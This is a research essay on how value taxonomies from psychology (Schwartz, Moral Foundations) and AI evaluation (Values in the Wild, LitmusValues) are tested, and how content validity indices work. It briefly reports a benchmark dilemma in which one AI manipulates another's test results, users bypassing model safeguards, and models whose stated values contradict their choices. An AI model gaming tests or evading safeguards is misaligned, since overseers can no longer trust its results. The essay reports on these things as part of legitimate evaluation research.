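If a taxonomy is wrong, items written for one value may correlate no more strongly with each other than with other items. Two factors may correlate so strongly that they are really one, and a badly mistaken model can produce an impossible correlation above 1. Researchers use fit statistics to summarise how well the model matches the data overall. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which no items are related, with a best score of 1. RMSEA and SRMR measure the remaining error. Schwartz and Cieciuch looked for a CFI of at least 0.90, an RMSEA no higher than 0.08 and an SRMR no higher than 0.06.

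Schwartz and Cieciuch tested each quarter of the circle separately, using answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The model for values that concern other people and nature met all three thresholds in every group except one, which missed the CFI threshold. The models for openness to change and for security and tradition met each threshold in at least 41 groups. But the model for achievement, power over people and power through wealth met the RMSEA threshold in only 22. The researchers then altered that model in the groups where it had failed, mostly by linking items with similar wording, and it became acceptable in every group. These changes need to be tested on new data, because the researchers chose them after seeing what had gone wrong.

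The unrepaired model also fitted better in more developed countries (its CFI correlated at 0.55 with the United Nations' Human Development Index). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest. If so, these three categories suit some societies better than others.

Factor analysis is good at testing separate categories, but Schwartz's theory also predicts that the values form a circle in a particular order. Multidimensional scaling maps each value as a point, placing values with high positive correlations close together. Researchers first subtract each person's average rating from their answers, so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a habit of giving high ratings. This forces some correlations to be negative, since nobody can rate everything above their own average, but it doesn't determine which values oppose each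 other. If the theory were wrong, power might appear beside concern for nature, or the points might not form a circle.

In the combined data, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. There are about three quadrillion ways to arrange 19 points around a circle, so chance is not a plausible explanation, although decades of revising the theory and questionnaire must have helped. The maps for all 49 groups matched the combined map on the first dimension, and 40 also matched on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second.

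The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a weaker record. Atari and colleagues report that its five-factor model fit better than simpler models in several countries but still fell substantially below the usual thresholds for fit. A British study found that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might describe the answers better, and a study of young Muslims in Pakistan could not reliably measure the original five.

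For the MFQ-2, the researchers wrote 116 new items and cut them to 90, then 71, then 50 after testing them on 840, 971 and 1,549 people. They gave the 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 more countries, dropped another 14, and reported a CFI of 0.979 for the remaining 36. That figure is inflated because it comes from the same answers the researchers used to choose the items, and from a method that lets every item load on every factor. In a stricter test across countries, the CFI was 0.896 and the SRMR 0.070, both narrowly missing the thresholds that Schwartz and Cieciuch used. The comparison is slightly unfair to the MFQ-2, which had to fit all six foundations at once. Even so, four of the 36 items loaded most strongly on the wrong foundation. For example, an item about loyalty in sports teams loaded 0.36 on authority and 0.10 on loyalty.

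### Whether the grouping holds across cultures

People in two countries can give the same answer for different reasons, or different answers even though they care equally about the value being measured. Measurement invariance means that the same items measure the same thing in different groups, and researchers usually test it in three steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, $\lambda_{jk}$, and scalar invariance further requires equal baselines, $\tau_j$.

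Suppose a Chilean and a Kenyan both care about purity at a strength of 2. An item about chastity has a loading of 1 in both countries, but its baseline is 1 in Chile and 2 in Kenya, so the Chilean will answer 3 and the Kenyan 4. A researcher who compared averages would conclude that Kenyans care more about purity, when they only respond differently to that item. If the loadings differed too, the item would be a better sign of purity in one country than in the other, and comparing purity's correlations between the countries would also be unsafe. If the configural step failed, the taxonomy would not describe one of the groups.

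Schwartz and Cieciuch counted a step as failed if the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by more than 0.01. For the values concerned with other people and nature, the CFI fell from 0.953 to 0.947 when they required equal loadings (the metric test), then to 0.877 when they also required equal baselines (the scalar test). The other quarters of the circle also failed the scalar test, and the achievement and power values narrowly failed the metric test even after repairs. The questionnaire can therefore support claims about which values matter most within a country, but not rankings of countries. Most groups were convenience samples, and only two of the 49, those in Ghana and South Africa, were in Africa.

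When a test fails, the problem may be the taxonomy or only the questionnaire. Schwartz's first survey asked people to rate abstract values, and its results did not support his theory among Black South African students and Ugandan teachers. According to *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, results from both populations did support it when researchers used a 29-item questionnaire with concrete descriptions of people. Retesting these populations was the right response, and the new results suggest that the abstract questions had caused the failure. A questionnaire can also be too short to distinguish all the values in a taxonomy. A 21-item version in the European Social Survey could separate only seven of the ten values it was supposed to measure.

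The evidence on Moral Foundations Theory is more mixed. Atari and colleagues describe a test of a 20-item questionnaire in 27 societies that found no invariance, and a comparison of Iran with the United States in which invariance failed at all three steps. Translators in Iran also struggled with an item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural". In contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* found support for the five foundations in data from 30 societies, although the loadings differed. Atari and colleagues object that this study sorted societies into just two types, WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD, which could hide differences within each.

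The MFQ-2 was tested with a less strict method called alignment, which looks for a solution in which most loadings and baselines are roughly equal across groups and only a few differ greatly. A scale counts as comparable if no more than 25% of these figures vary between groups. Care was well within the limit, with 5.3% of its baselines varying. Loyalty barely passed at 24.6%, and purity failed at 39.5%. The least consistent purity item compared the human body to a temple. A developer who counted examples of "purity" from several countries might therefore be combining examples of different concepts.

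### How researchers found missing concerns

Psychologists have discovered some of the most important gaps through argument. In the mid-twentieth century, Lawrence Kohlberg asked people to reason about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and placed their answers in a series of stages, with abstract principles of justice at the top. EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* notes that critics complained he had relied mainly on male subjects. *The moral justification scale* (2000) summarises Carol Gilligan's objection that his system penalised people who thought about what a decision would do to relationships. Better statistics on his scores would not have exposed this problem, because the system could record a concern for relationships only as a less mature answer. The scores therefore couldn't reveal that it might be a different kind of moral reasoning.

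Gilligan associated care with women and justice with men. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), combined the results of existing studies and found only small differences. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care reasoning, and men scored 0.19 higher on justice reasoning. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that men and women have separate moralities. But it doesn't bear on Gilligan's other claim, that Kohlberg had undervalued an area of moral concern. Most later taxonomies have included care as a separate category.

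Haidt argued more broadly that psychologists, who were mostly secular and politically liberal, had taken their own concerns about harm and fairness for the whole of morality. A questionnaire about only harm and fairness would not measure moral concerns about purity. In research in India, for example, Brahmins considered it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this would violate rules about purity.

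Critics then found gaps in Haidt's own list. Economic conservatives complained that its fairness foundation did not reflect their belief that people should get what they have earned. According to the encyclopedia article *Moral foundations theory*, Haidt responded by proposing liberty as a sixth foundation and making fairness mainly about proportionality. Other critics objected that the theory ignored equality. The MFQ-2 measures proportionality and equality but not liberty. It also omits *qeirat*, a concern with honour and the protection of one's family, which Atari himself had proposed as a foundation after research in Iran.

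The people who noticed these gaps often held the missing concern or had studied people who did. Adding reviewers who share the authors' outlook is therefore unlikely to reveal many gaps.

### Checking the categories against everyday events

A more systematic way to find gaps is to ask people what moral events they experience, without showing them the list, and then check whether their answers fit the categories. Hofmann's team sent 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five signals a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour and, if so, described it in their own words. Of the 13,240 responses, 3,828 reported such an event.

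The five original foundations covered 80.1% of the events. Care accounted for 50.6% and fairness 13.9%, followed by authority (5.6%), purity (5.2%) and loyalty (4.8%). The researchers sorted the rest into honesty (12.8%), self-discipline (3.8%) and liberty (3.3%). In the blog post *Some good news about everyday moral life*, Sena Koleva, who helped to develop the original questionnaire, called the result "resounding support" for the theory. The result does support the theory, because participants could have mentioned anything. But the five foundations covered 86.1% of moral acts and only 73.5% of immoral ones, so the theory was worse at describing what people thought was wrong. Honesty, which was not one of the five, came up more than twice as often as authority. Koleva wrote that her team had been discussing adding honesty, liberty and self-discipline for over a year, but the MFQ-2, which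 she co-wrote, includes none of them.

The study also gives some support to Haidt's charge. Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, and loyalty, authority and purity less often. The differences were modest, but a team whose members shared the same politics and wrote examples from their own experience would probably produce a slightly skewed dataset. Counting events from the past hour also favours common acts over rare and serious ones, so these percentages could inform the frequency part of a blueprint but not the seriousness part.

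Yudkin and colleagues concluded that the moral foundations can't account for all the variety in everyday moral experience. They trained a language model on posts that people had coded, used it to label 369,161 posts, and compared the labels with the foundations that a dictionary of moral words detected in each post. The labels for fairness in procedures, in sharing things out and in returning favours all correlated with the fairness foundation, at between 0.20 and 0.29. But lying, revealing secrets, invading privacy and failing to do what someone expects in a relationship had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. Part of the mismatch may come from the dictionary, because a post about a secret need not contain any of its words.

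The two findings are compatible, because a taxonomy with broad enough categories can include nearly every event without separating different moral questions. One Reddit user wondered whether it was wrong not to hang up other people's clothes after taking them out of the washing machine. A coder could put this under care, but that category would not distinguish it from visiting a sick friend, and it would leave out the actual question of what people who share a home owe each other. An auditor should therefore check both how many events a taxonomy covers and whether cases in the same category raise the same moral question.

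The Reddit list is also limited because Reddit's users are mostly young, write in English, and rarely ask strangers about acts that are obviously terrible. When the researchers asked a sample of 510 Americans, matched to the census, to describe a time they had worried about being in the wrong, the frequencies of the 29 types correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit. This makes the list more credible for the United States, but the researchers expect people in collectivist societies to describe even more dilemmas about obligations to others.

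### Concerns that nobody wrote an item for

Factor analysis can only group the items a questionnaire includes. If none of them are about honesty, the analysis cannot produce an honesty factor. The fit statistics may still be excellent, because they measure only how well the model explains the correlations between the items present.

The method can also narrow an existing category. Atari and colleagues define equality as equal treatment and equal outcomes, but all six equality items in the final MFQ-2 are about sharing money, rewards or resources. Someone who believed strongly that rich and poor should get the same hearing in court could still score low on equality. The original pool contained an item about laws treating everyone fairly, but it did not clearly belong to either equality or proportionality, and it isn't among the final 36. Items with similar wording tend to correlate strongly,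 so selecting items by their loadings can favour repetition over breadth. The researchers removed some redundant items to prevent this, but three of the six equality items are still about people having the same income or amount of money.

Schwartz and Cieciuch measured humility, one of their 19 values, with three items. In 45 of the 49 groups, these items were too weakly related to form a reliable scale. The researchers suggest that humility combines self-restraint with putting other people first, and that a set of very similar items may be unable to capture both. A dataset builder who dropped every category with low reliability would lose humility, regardless of its importance.

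Related moral problems do not always occur together. Concealing the truth and telling a hurtful truth are both questions of honesty, but the same situation rarely involves both, so factor analysis, which groups types that appear together, would tend to separate them. Yudkin and colleagues therefore decided not to use it to group their 29 types of moral problem.

Schwartz's circular map of values partly overcomes the limit, because researchers can use it to predict what lies between known values. Schwartz added humility to represent a motive between obeying social expectations and caring for others, and its items fell in that part of the map. Researchers who find a wide gap between two neighbouring values can look for a missing value there. But the map has only two dimensions, so omitting a concern unrelated to either of them would leave no visible gap.

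## Testing the taxonomies used for AI values

Researchers seldom test lists of values for AI as rigorously as psychologists tested Schwartz's circle. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models and found that only three reported a statistic on whether their results were stable. The categories behind such instruments come from human psychology, from text that models have written or from developers' own documents, and the source of a list affects what it is likely to miss.

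### Items that predict people's values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took Schwartz's ten values as given and tested whether individual items matched their labels. They suspected that labels in existing datasets recorded annotators' stereotypes about what a text expresses. They drew 20 items from each of two datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked 40 people per item whether they would act or reply that way. They then compared the answers with the same people's scores on a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items correlated with the value on their label. With only 20 items from each dataset, the true rates could be much higher, but they would still be poor. One item, about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, was labelled "universalism" (concern for all people and for nature), but people who scored higher on universalism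 were less likely to endorse it.

For their own benchmark, the researchers collected 104 real questions from chat logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each of the 520 replies on how similar it was to their own thoughts. The researchers kept a link between a reply and a value if the correlation was statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

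Of 5,200 possible links between replies and values, 549 passed. Many are probably flukes, because with 46 raters about 4% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 220, would pass by chance. Han and colleagues point out that when a reply is linked to two values, they are usually neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as his theory predicts. But people's scores on neighbouring values tend to rise together anyway, so a reply linked to one value by chance would often be linked to its neighbour too. The 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire is also too short to tell all ten values apart.

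Statements that correlate with a value may also be unsuitable for teaching it to a model. One reply to the question "What is love?" describes it as a mixture of emotional connection, shared experiences and dedication. People who agreed with this reply tended to score higher on power and lower on benevolence. Even if that link is real, nobody would use the reply to teach a model about power. Selecting statements by correlation also excludes those that everyone accepts, because they can't correlate with anything. If people of every outlook would return a lost wallet, a question about doing so would be excluded, although it is plainly about honesty. The researchers deliberately favoured questions that divide people, which makes sense for telling respondents apart, but a training set chosen this way would lose the moral commitments that people share most widely.

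### Categories from models' own text

Psychologists have long taken value words from dictionaries. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead took them from four collections of text produced by language models. A language model broke the longer answers into short statements that reveal a value, such as encouragement to take a hard course for the sake of a career. A second model, Kaleido, then named the values behind the statements. This produced 1,183 distinct labels across the four collections, which the researchers reduced to 123 by removing near-duplicates and keeping the more frequent label each time.

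Next they measured how strongly models held each value. They generated one request for advice per value and put all 123 requests to 33 models, each under 21 different instructions, which gave 693 "subjects". Another model scored the answers on every value. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, then grouped the values whose scores rose and fell together. After dropping values that didn't fit clearly anywhere, the researchers kept five factors:

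- Social Responsibility, including equity, empathy and teamwork
- Risk-Taking, including challenge, boldness and adventure
- Rule-Following, including order, responsibility and prudence
- Self-Competence, including confidence, impact and achievement
- Rationality, including objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence

They compared this system with Schwartz's in three ways. First, they tested how well each system fitted the measurements, using all the data for Schwartz's but, for their own, only the half they had not used to build it. Second, they tested whether models' value scores could predict which of two models was safer on an existing benchmark. Third, they trained a model towards a target on each value and scored how harmless and helpful its replies became.

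| Test | Five factors | Schwartz's four broad groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: CFI (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Fit: RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Picking the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Harmlessness after training | −1.26 | not tested | −1.40 |
| Helpfulness after training | 2.16 | not tested | 2.13 |

None of these systems fits well. All of them miss Schwartz and Cieciuch's thresholds of 0.90 for CFI and 0.08 for RMSEA, and the five factors had the worst RMSEA. The comparison also favours the new system, which was built from answers by the same models, with awkward values discarded in the process. Schwartz's categories were represented by whichever words a program judged closest to them in meaning. The safety results overlap, and the gains from training are small.

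The training targets deserve a closer look, because they came from preference pairs. For each value, the researchers chose the target $x$ that minimised

$$\sum \left(|x - v_w| - |x - v_l|\right)$$

where $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the value scores of the preferred and rejected replies. This finds a direction more than an amount. Once $x$ lies beyond the preferred reply, on the far side from the rejected one, moving it further changes nothing for that pair. The targets came out at the ends of the scale, −1 for Risk-Taking and 1 for everything else, as if a reply could never follow rules too closely. Self-Competence also got a 1, although it had counted against a model in the safety test.

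As evidence that their vocabulary was comprehensive, Ye and colleagues looked for its 123 values in 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 in each. A detector that finds so many values in an ordinary conversation would make most lists of values look comprehensive. Schwartz's list of only ten values covered 93% of the conversations.

The five factors would be too broad to use as rows in a blueprint. Social Responsibility includes more than forty values, among them honesty, justice, environmental sustainability and work-life balance, so a dataset with a thousand examples of teamwork and none of honesty would still fill that row.

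### Values in real conversations

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a taxonomy from real conversations with Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment more than fact. Claude then named each value the AI expressed in one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct values, such as clarity and patient wellbeing. A clustering program grouped similar labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and evidence), social, protective and personal.

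The main figures are consistent with each other. The five most common labels, led by helpfulness and professionalism, total about 0.95 mentions per conversation out of an average of 4.0, which matches the reported share of nearly 24%. But such counts depend heavily on the instructions. Claude found explicitly stated user values in 45.1% of conversations when instructed to look for them, but treated them as present in 64.3% when asked how the AI had responded to users' values.

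Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels fit the text, but not that Claude found every value or that the five categories are the right ones. Labels that fit the text can also mislead. For example, "authenticity" was the value users expressed most often, but it came up most in requests for marketing content, fiction and job-hunting materials.

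The method's great strength is that it can find values nobody anticipated. The list includes filial piety, a child's duty to a parent. It also includes dominance and amorality, which led the researchers to conversations where users may have bypassed the model's safeguards. However, rare concerns are largely missing because the researchers protected privacy by removing anything found in only one or a few conversations.

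Huang and colleagues observe that many of the values Claude expressed fit the "helpful, honest, harmless" framework behind its training, and take this as a sign that the system generally behaves as intended. This fit is a weak test of the framework itself, because Anthropic trained Claude on those aims and Claude also did the labelling, which the researchers admit may have biased it towards finding helpfulness. If the training had neglected some value, Claude would seldom have expressed it and the list would probably lack it. The 2,483 values that users stated are a better place to look for omissions, since they don't come from a model trained on the framework.

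### Whether models should share people's value structure

Both methods give prominence to values that human taxonomies barely mention. More than half of the values Huang's team counted were practical or epistemic, and Ye's Rationality factor had no correlation above 0.47 with any of Schwartz's ten values. Ye's other factors seem closer to Schwartz's values. Social Responsibility correlated with benevolence and Self-Competence with achievement, both at about 0.65, while Risk-Taking correlated negatively with security.

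Some overlap is likely, because models learn from human writing and would pick up which values people tend to praise together. But Schwartz and Bilsky explained their categories by the needs of people who have bodies and live in societies. People with limited time and energy may also have to choose between getting ahead and looking after others, a choice that a model answering thousands of people at once does not face.

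The evidence for a structure in models is also hard to interpret. Of the 21 instructions in Ye's study, 19 told the model to desire one of Schwartz's values, such as an exciting life, one told it to care about animals, and one did not steer it at all. The five factors may therefore describe how models act out instructions as much as what they favour by default. The instructions also make the poor fit of Schwartz's categories more striking, since nearly all of them were based on his own values.

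A model's answers to a human questionnaire are also weak evidence of how it behaves. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC, in which models' questionnaire answers had a median correlation of 0.04 with their responses to concrete situations. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank sixteen values, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for one model and −0.32 for the other. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but it came first in the ranking inferred from their choices.

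How values group together in models has limited relevance to an audit of training data. The data should cover what matters to people, so honesty and empathy both belong in the blueprint even if their scores rise together across models. The grouping might help to decide how many examples each value needs if teaching one value improved another, but correlations across finished models can't establish whether it does.

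### Sixteen classes from two companies' documents

The sixteen values in that experiment make up LitmusValues. Chiu and colleagues condensed the principles in an earlier version of Claude's constitution and the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into classes such as Truthfulness, Care, Privacy and Creativity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote dilemmas about risky AI behaviour, named the values behind each choice and sorted them into the classes. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting down the other AI would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind it, and a chess rating system turns the wins into a ranking.

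Two human annotators checked 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas by rating how strongly each named value supported its action. The ratings averaged 4.25 out of 5, so the annotators mostly accepted Claude's labels. They also agreed reasonably well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.61, a statistic that gives partial credit when two ratings are close. But agreeing that truthfulness supports reporting the faked results, for example, doesn't show that Claude found every value at stake, or that these sixteen classes are the ones to use.

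There is some evidence that the classes capture real differences in behaviour. Across 28 models, the priority given to six of the sixteen classes correlated with scores on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Models that ranked privacy higher scored better (correlation 0.51), and those that ranked care higher scored worse (−0.48). Chance alone would produce about one such result in sixteen tests, but many of the models are closely related, so the effective sample is smaller than 28.

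The assignment of principles to classes is less convincing. OpenAI's instruction to format text with Markdown and LaTeX is assigned to Truthfulness and Equal Treatment, among others. One of Anthropic's principles has eleven labels, eight of which are not among the sixteen classes. Four other Anthropic principles ask for responses unlikely to offend people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. All four are assigned to Respect and Equal Treatment, which cover consideration for those people but not what they value. The researchers acknowledge that their framework may lean towards Western ideas.

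### The circularity of auditing against a document

If a developer sorts a dataset into these sixteen classes and finds plenty of examples in each, the data match the two documents. The developer still can't tell from this whether the documents left something out, because anything they omitted has no class that could turn up empty. For example, none of the sixteen classes is specifically about loyalty, tradition or family obligation. An auditor could file a case about caring for an ageing father under Care, along with one about comforting a stranger, and the totals would look complete even if the first case were missing.

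A developer might answer that it aims to cover only its own document, so nothing outside that document counts as a gap. This is right if the developer claims only to have covered the document. A bank that trains staff on its code of conduct need not cover all of ethics, and an audit against a published document lets outsiders check whether a company does what it said it would.

Chiu and colleagues go further, calling the principles "reliable guides" to the values AI models should uphold because extensive user feedback shaped them. But some of Anthropic's principles came from the list used in *Constitutional AI*, which the paper acknowledges was ad hoc. User feedback also leaves out people who never use the product, such as the father whose son asks an assistant whether he must visit him. And users respond to the answers they get, so they are more likely to report a bad answer than to point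 out a subject missing from the principles.

Both companies have since replaced or reorganised these documents. No revision could improve a document that was correct by definition, so the companies presumably judged the old versions against some other standard. An auditor who wants to find omissions also needs a standard outside the document.

Developers can test a taxonomy by comparing it with a list of different origin and looking for categories that have no counterpart. Ye's team compared Schwartz's ten values with an earlier list, which other researchers had made by asking models to name their own values, and found that the earlier list lacked achievement, self-direction and hedonism. A comparison of the sixteen LitmusValues classes with Moral Foundations Theory shows that LitmusValues lacks loyalty, authority and purity, and that the theory lacks privacy and truthfulness. A developer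 with good reasons for leaving a category out can state them.

This only works if the lists come from different sources. Many of the values in Ye's vocabulary came from Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, whose values came from GPT-4. A concern missing from GPT-4's output could therefore be missing from both ValuePrism and Ye's vocabulary, and its absence from both would not be evidence that it doesn't matter.

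## Rating items for relevance and completeness

Once developers have a taxonomy, someone has to judge whether each example belongs in the dataset and whether anything is missing. Psychologists usually ask a panel and have several formulas for turning its votes into a score. These formulas help find items that don't belong, but a dataset can get a perfect score even when most of its domain is missing.

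### Scoring one item

C. H. Lawshe published the best-known formula in 1975, for tests used in hiring. Each panellist calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If $n$ of $N$ panellists call it essential, the content validity ratio is

$$CVR = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

which runs from −1 (nobody) through 0 (exactly half) to 1 (everybody). Suppose a scenario for a dataset about privacy describes a carer who secretly reads an elderly woman's letters to check whether somebody is defrauding her. Nine of ten panellists call it essential, so the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.80.

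*Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) calculates how many votes an item needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, treating a chance vote as a coin toss. A panel of ten needs nine votes, because ten tosses produce nine or more heads about 1% of the time, but eight or more 5.5% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. Panels of five, six or seven must be unanimous, while a panel of 40 needs only 26 votes. The paper also reports that an earlier team's exact calculation was one vote too low for every panel size from 5 to 40.

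The content validity index (CVI) is simpler. Panellists rate how relevant an item is, often on a four-point scale, and the item's CVI is the share who give one of the top two ratings. If nine of the ten do so for the carer scenario, its CVI is 0.90. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) defends the index as easy to compute and understand, but points out that it makes no allowance for chance. The paper's solution is a modified kappa,

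$$k^* = \frac{CVI - P_c}{1 - P_c}, \qquad P_c = \frac{N!}{A!\,(N-A)!} \times 0.5^N$$

where $A$ is the number of favourable panellists and $P_c$ is the probability of getting exactly that number by tossing coins. For nine of ten, $P_c$ is 10/1024, or about 0.01, and kappa is 0.90, almost the same as the CVI. The correction matters more for small panels. Two votes out of three give a CVI of 0.67 but a kappa of only 0.47.

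| Favourable votes out of 10 | Lawshe's ratio | Item CVI | Corrected kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Researchers often require a CVI of at least 0.78 and a kappa of at least 0.74, as in *Development and initial validation of a modular life-course health education*, a study of a Chinese health questionnaire. An item with eight votes out of ten would pass both tests but fail Lawshe's. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond cite a more lenient rule, which requires only seven of ten experts to agree that an item fits its category. Because these thresholds differ, developers should choose one before they see the votes.

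The coin-toss assumption also underestimates how often panellists will agree by chance, because some people will call almost anything relevant to morality. If every panellist said yes to 80% of items regardless of content, an item would get nine or ten votes 38% of the time. Developers can test for this by including a few items that plainly don't belong, such as a question about which font to use in a letter.

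Lawshe's question needs some adapting for training data. No single scenario is essential to a dataset of 100,000, since removing it would change very little. It makes more sense to ask whether each cell of the blueprint is essential, and to rate the examples in it only for relevance.

Researchers score a whole set of items with a scale-level CVI, which they calculate in one of two ways. One method averages the item CVIs, and the other takes the share of items that every panellist rated relevant. *The content validity index* (2006) found that papers on nursing questionnaires used both methods without acknowledging that there was a choice. If a panel of ten gives five items ten votes each and another five items nine, the first method gives 0.95 and the second 0.50. The second method tends to give lower scores as the panel grows. If each panellist independently approves 95% of items, a panel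 of three would unanimously approve about 86% of them, but a panel of ten only about 60%.

### Sorting examples without their labels

A panellist who sees a scenario labelled "fairness" may accept the label without much thought. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn that experts who know what an item is supposed to measure may unconsciously rate it too favourably to please the researchers. In a sorting test, judges instead see definitions of several categories and a shuffled set of items, and put each item in the category they think it fits.

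Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, describe two scores for this test, which James Anderson and David Gerbing introduced in 1991. If $n_c$ of $N$ judges choose the intended category and $n_o$ choose the most popular wrong one, the scores are

$$p_{sa} = \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad c_{sv} = \frac{n_c - n_o}{N}$$

Suppose 14 of 20 judges sort a scenario about queue-jumping under fairness, as its author intended, and the other six all choose respect for authority. The first score is 0.70 and the second is 0.40. If the six had split evenly among three other categories, the first score would still be 0.70, but the second would be 0.60. A second score of 0.40 suggests that the scenario, or the definition of fairness, isn't clearly distinct from authority.

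Anderson and Gerbing preferred untrained judges who resembled the people who would later answer the questionnaire. They tried the test on 35 personality items with two groups of 20 students, and the scores predicted how strongly the items loaded on their factors in a later analysis. This is useful to developers because sorting costs much less than collecting hundreds of people's answers.

The scores depend heavily on which other categories the judges can choose from. Colquitt and colleagues compare published results from a similar test, in which judges rate how well each item fits each definition. On a measure of distinctiveness that runs from −1 to 1, one scale scored 0.06 against closely related constructs, while another scored 0.37 against less similar ones. A developer could therefore get a misleadingly high score for a loyalty category by testing it against table manners instead of a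 closer category, such as respect for authority.

Sorting also works badly for scenarios where values conflict. If a woman lies to protect a friend's feelings, half the judges might choose honesty and the other half care, so the second score would be zero even though the scenario illustrates the conflict well. Rating handles this better because judges can rate the scenario high for both honesty and care and low for authority.

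Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe a way to hide the categories from the experts altogether. Experts rate how similar the items in each pair are, and multidimensional scaling, the technique behind the maps of Schwartz's values, shows whether the items cluster into the blueprint's categories. Rating every pair soon becomes impractical because 100 items make 4,950 pairs, so some researchers have given experts only a sample of the items.

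### A perfect score for a dataset about theft

A dataset of 100 scenarios, all about theft, could get perfect relevance ratings and still be incomplete. Its scenarios might include someone stealing a bicycle, a cashier pocketing change and a student taking a flatmate's food. If ten panellists agreed that every scenario was relevant to morality, each item would have a CVI and a Lawshe ratio of 1.00, and the whole dataset would score 1.00 by either method. But it would contain nothing about cruelty, broken promises or the care of children.

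Now suppose the developer adds 20 scenarios about boasting and modesty, which only seven of the ten panellists regard as moral matters. The dataset now covers more of morality, but its average CVI falls from 1.00 to 0.95. If the developer then removes every item with a CVI below 0.78, the average returns to 1.00, but the dataset again covers only theft. Using the CVI as a target can therefore make coverage worse.

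A sorting test wouldn't expose the problem either, because the judges would correctly put all 100 scenarios under theft. Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the methods they studied tests for missing content. In the Chinese health study, experts could mention missing topics in written comments. The researchers used these comments to revise the questionnaire but didn't count them in the CVI, so the published index leaves out what was probably the best evidence of gaps.

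Panellists need a separate question about completeness, preferably before they see any examples, because reading 100 scenarios about theft would make it harder to think of other topics. They can each list the topics that a dataset with the stated domain should include, and the developer can look for those topics in the data. Reviewers have tried both kinds of check on values datasets. Philosophers relabelled examples from ETHICS, and annotators looked for values missing from ValuePrism.

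### Relevance, comprehensiveness and comprehensibility

Health researchers have gone furthest in separating these questions. They rely on questionnaires to ask patients about things such as pain and fatigue, and an initiative called COSMIN sets standards for judging those questionnaires. For *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018) surveyed 159 experts from 21 countries over four rounds, revising each proposal until at least 67% agreed.

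The resulting standards have five criteria for relevance, one for comprehensiveness and four for comprehensibility, and reviewers rate each aspect separately. A fatigue questionnaire could ask only relevant questions but leave out difficulty concentrating, or it could cover everything in language that patients misunderstand. Terwee and colleagues point out that a highly reliable questionnaire can still measure an incomplete construct.

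The surveyed experts agreed that comprehensiveness didn't apply to large banks of questions. The steering committee overruled them after members who tried out the standards argued that a large bank could still omit something patients cared about. The same argument applies to a dataset with 100,000 examples.

For the highest rating, researchers must ask at least seven patients and seven professionals. Terwee and colleagues call patients "the primary experts", since a doctor may understand the causes of fatigue without knowing what it stops someone doing at home. Both groups judge relevance and comprehensiveness. Only patients judge comprehensibility, preferably in interviews, because a professional can't show how a patient will understand a question. Researchers who want to use the questionnaire with a different population should evaluate its content again with that population.

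Patients who are asked what a questionnaire is missing will usually name something, and the researchers then have to decide whether it is an important gap, a variation on an existing question or part of a different construct. The standards are based on agreement among researchers, and Terwee and colleagues did not test whether questionnaires that meet them produce better measurements.

The approach has spread beyond health. In *Content validity of measures in early numeracy in children*, Speyer, Hakkarainen and colleagues (2024) applied it to six tests of young children's number skills. They found no high-quality evidence that the tests' content was adequate or inadequate, so they could not recommend any of them. A values dataset published without a panel study would also lack such evidence.

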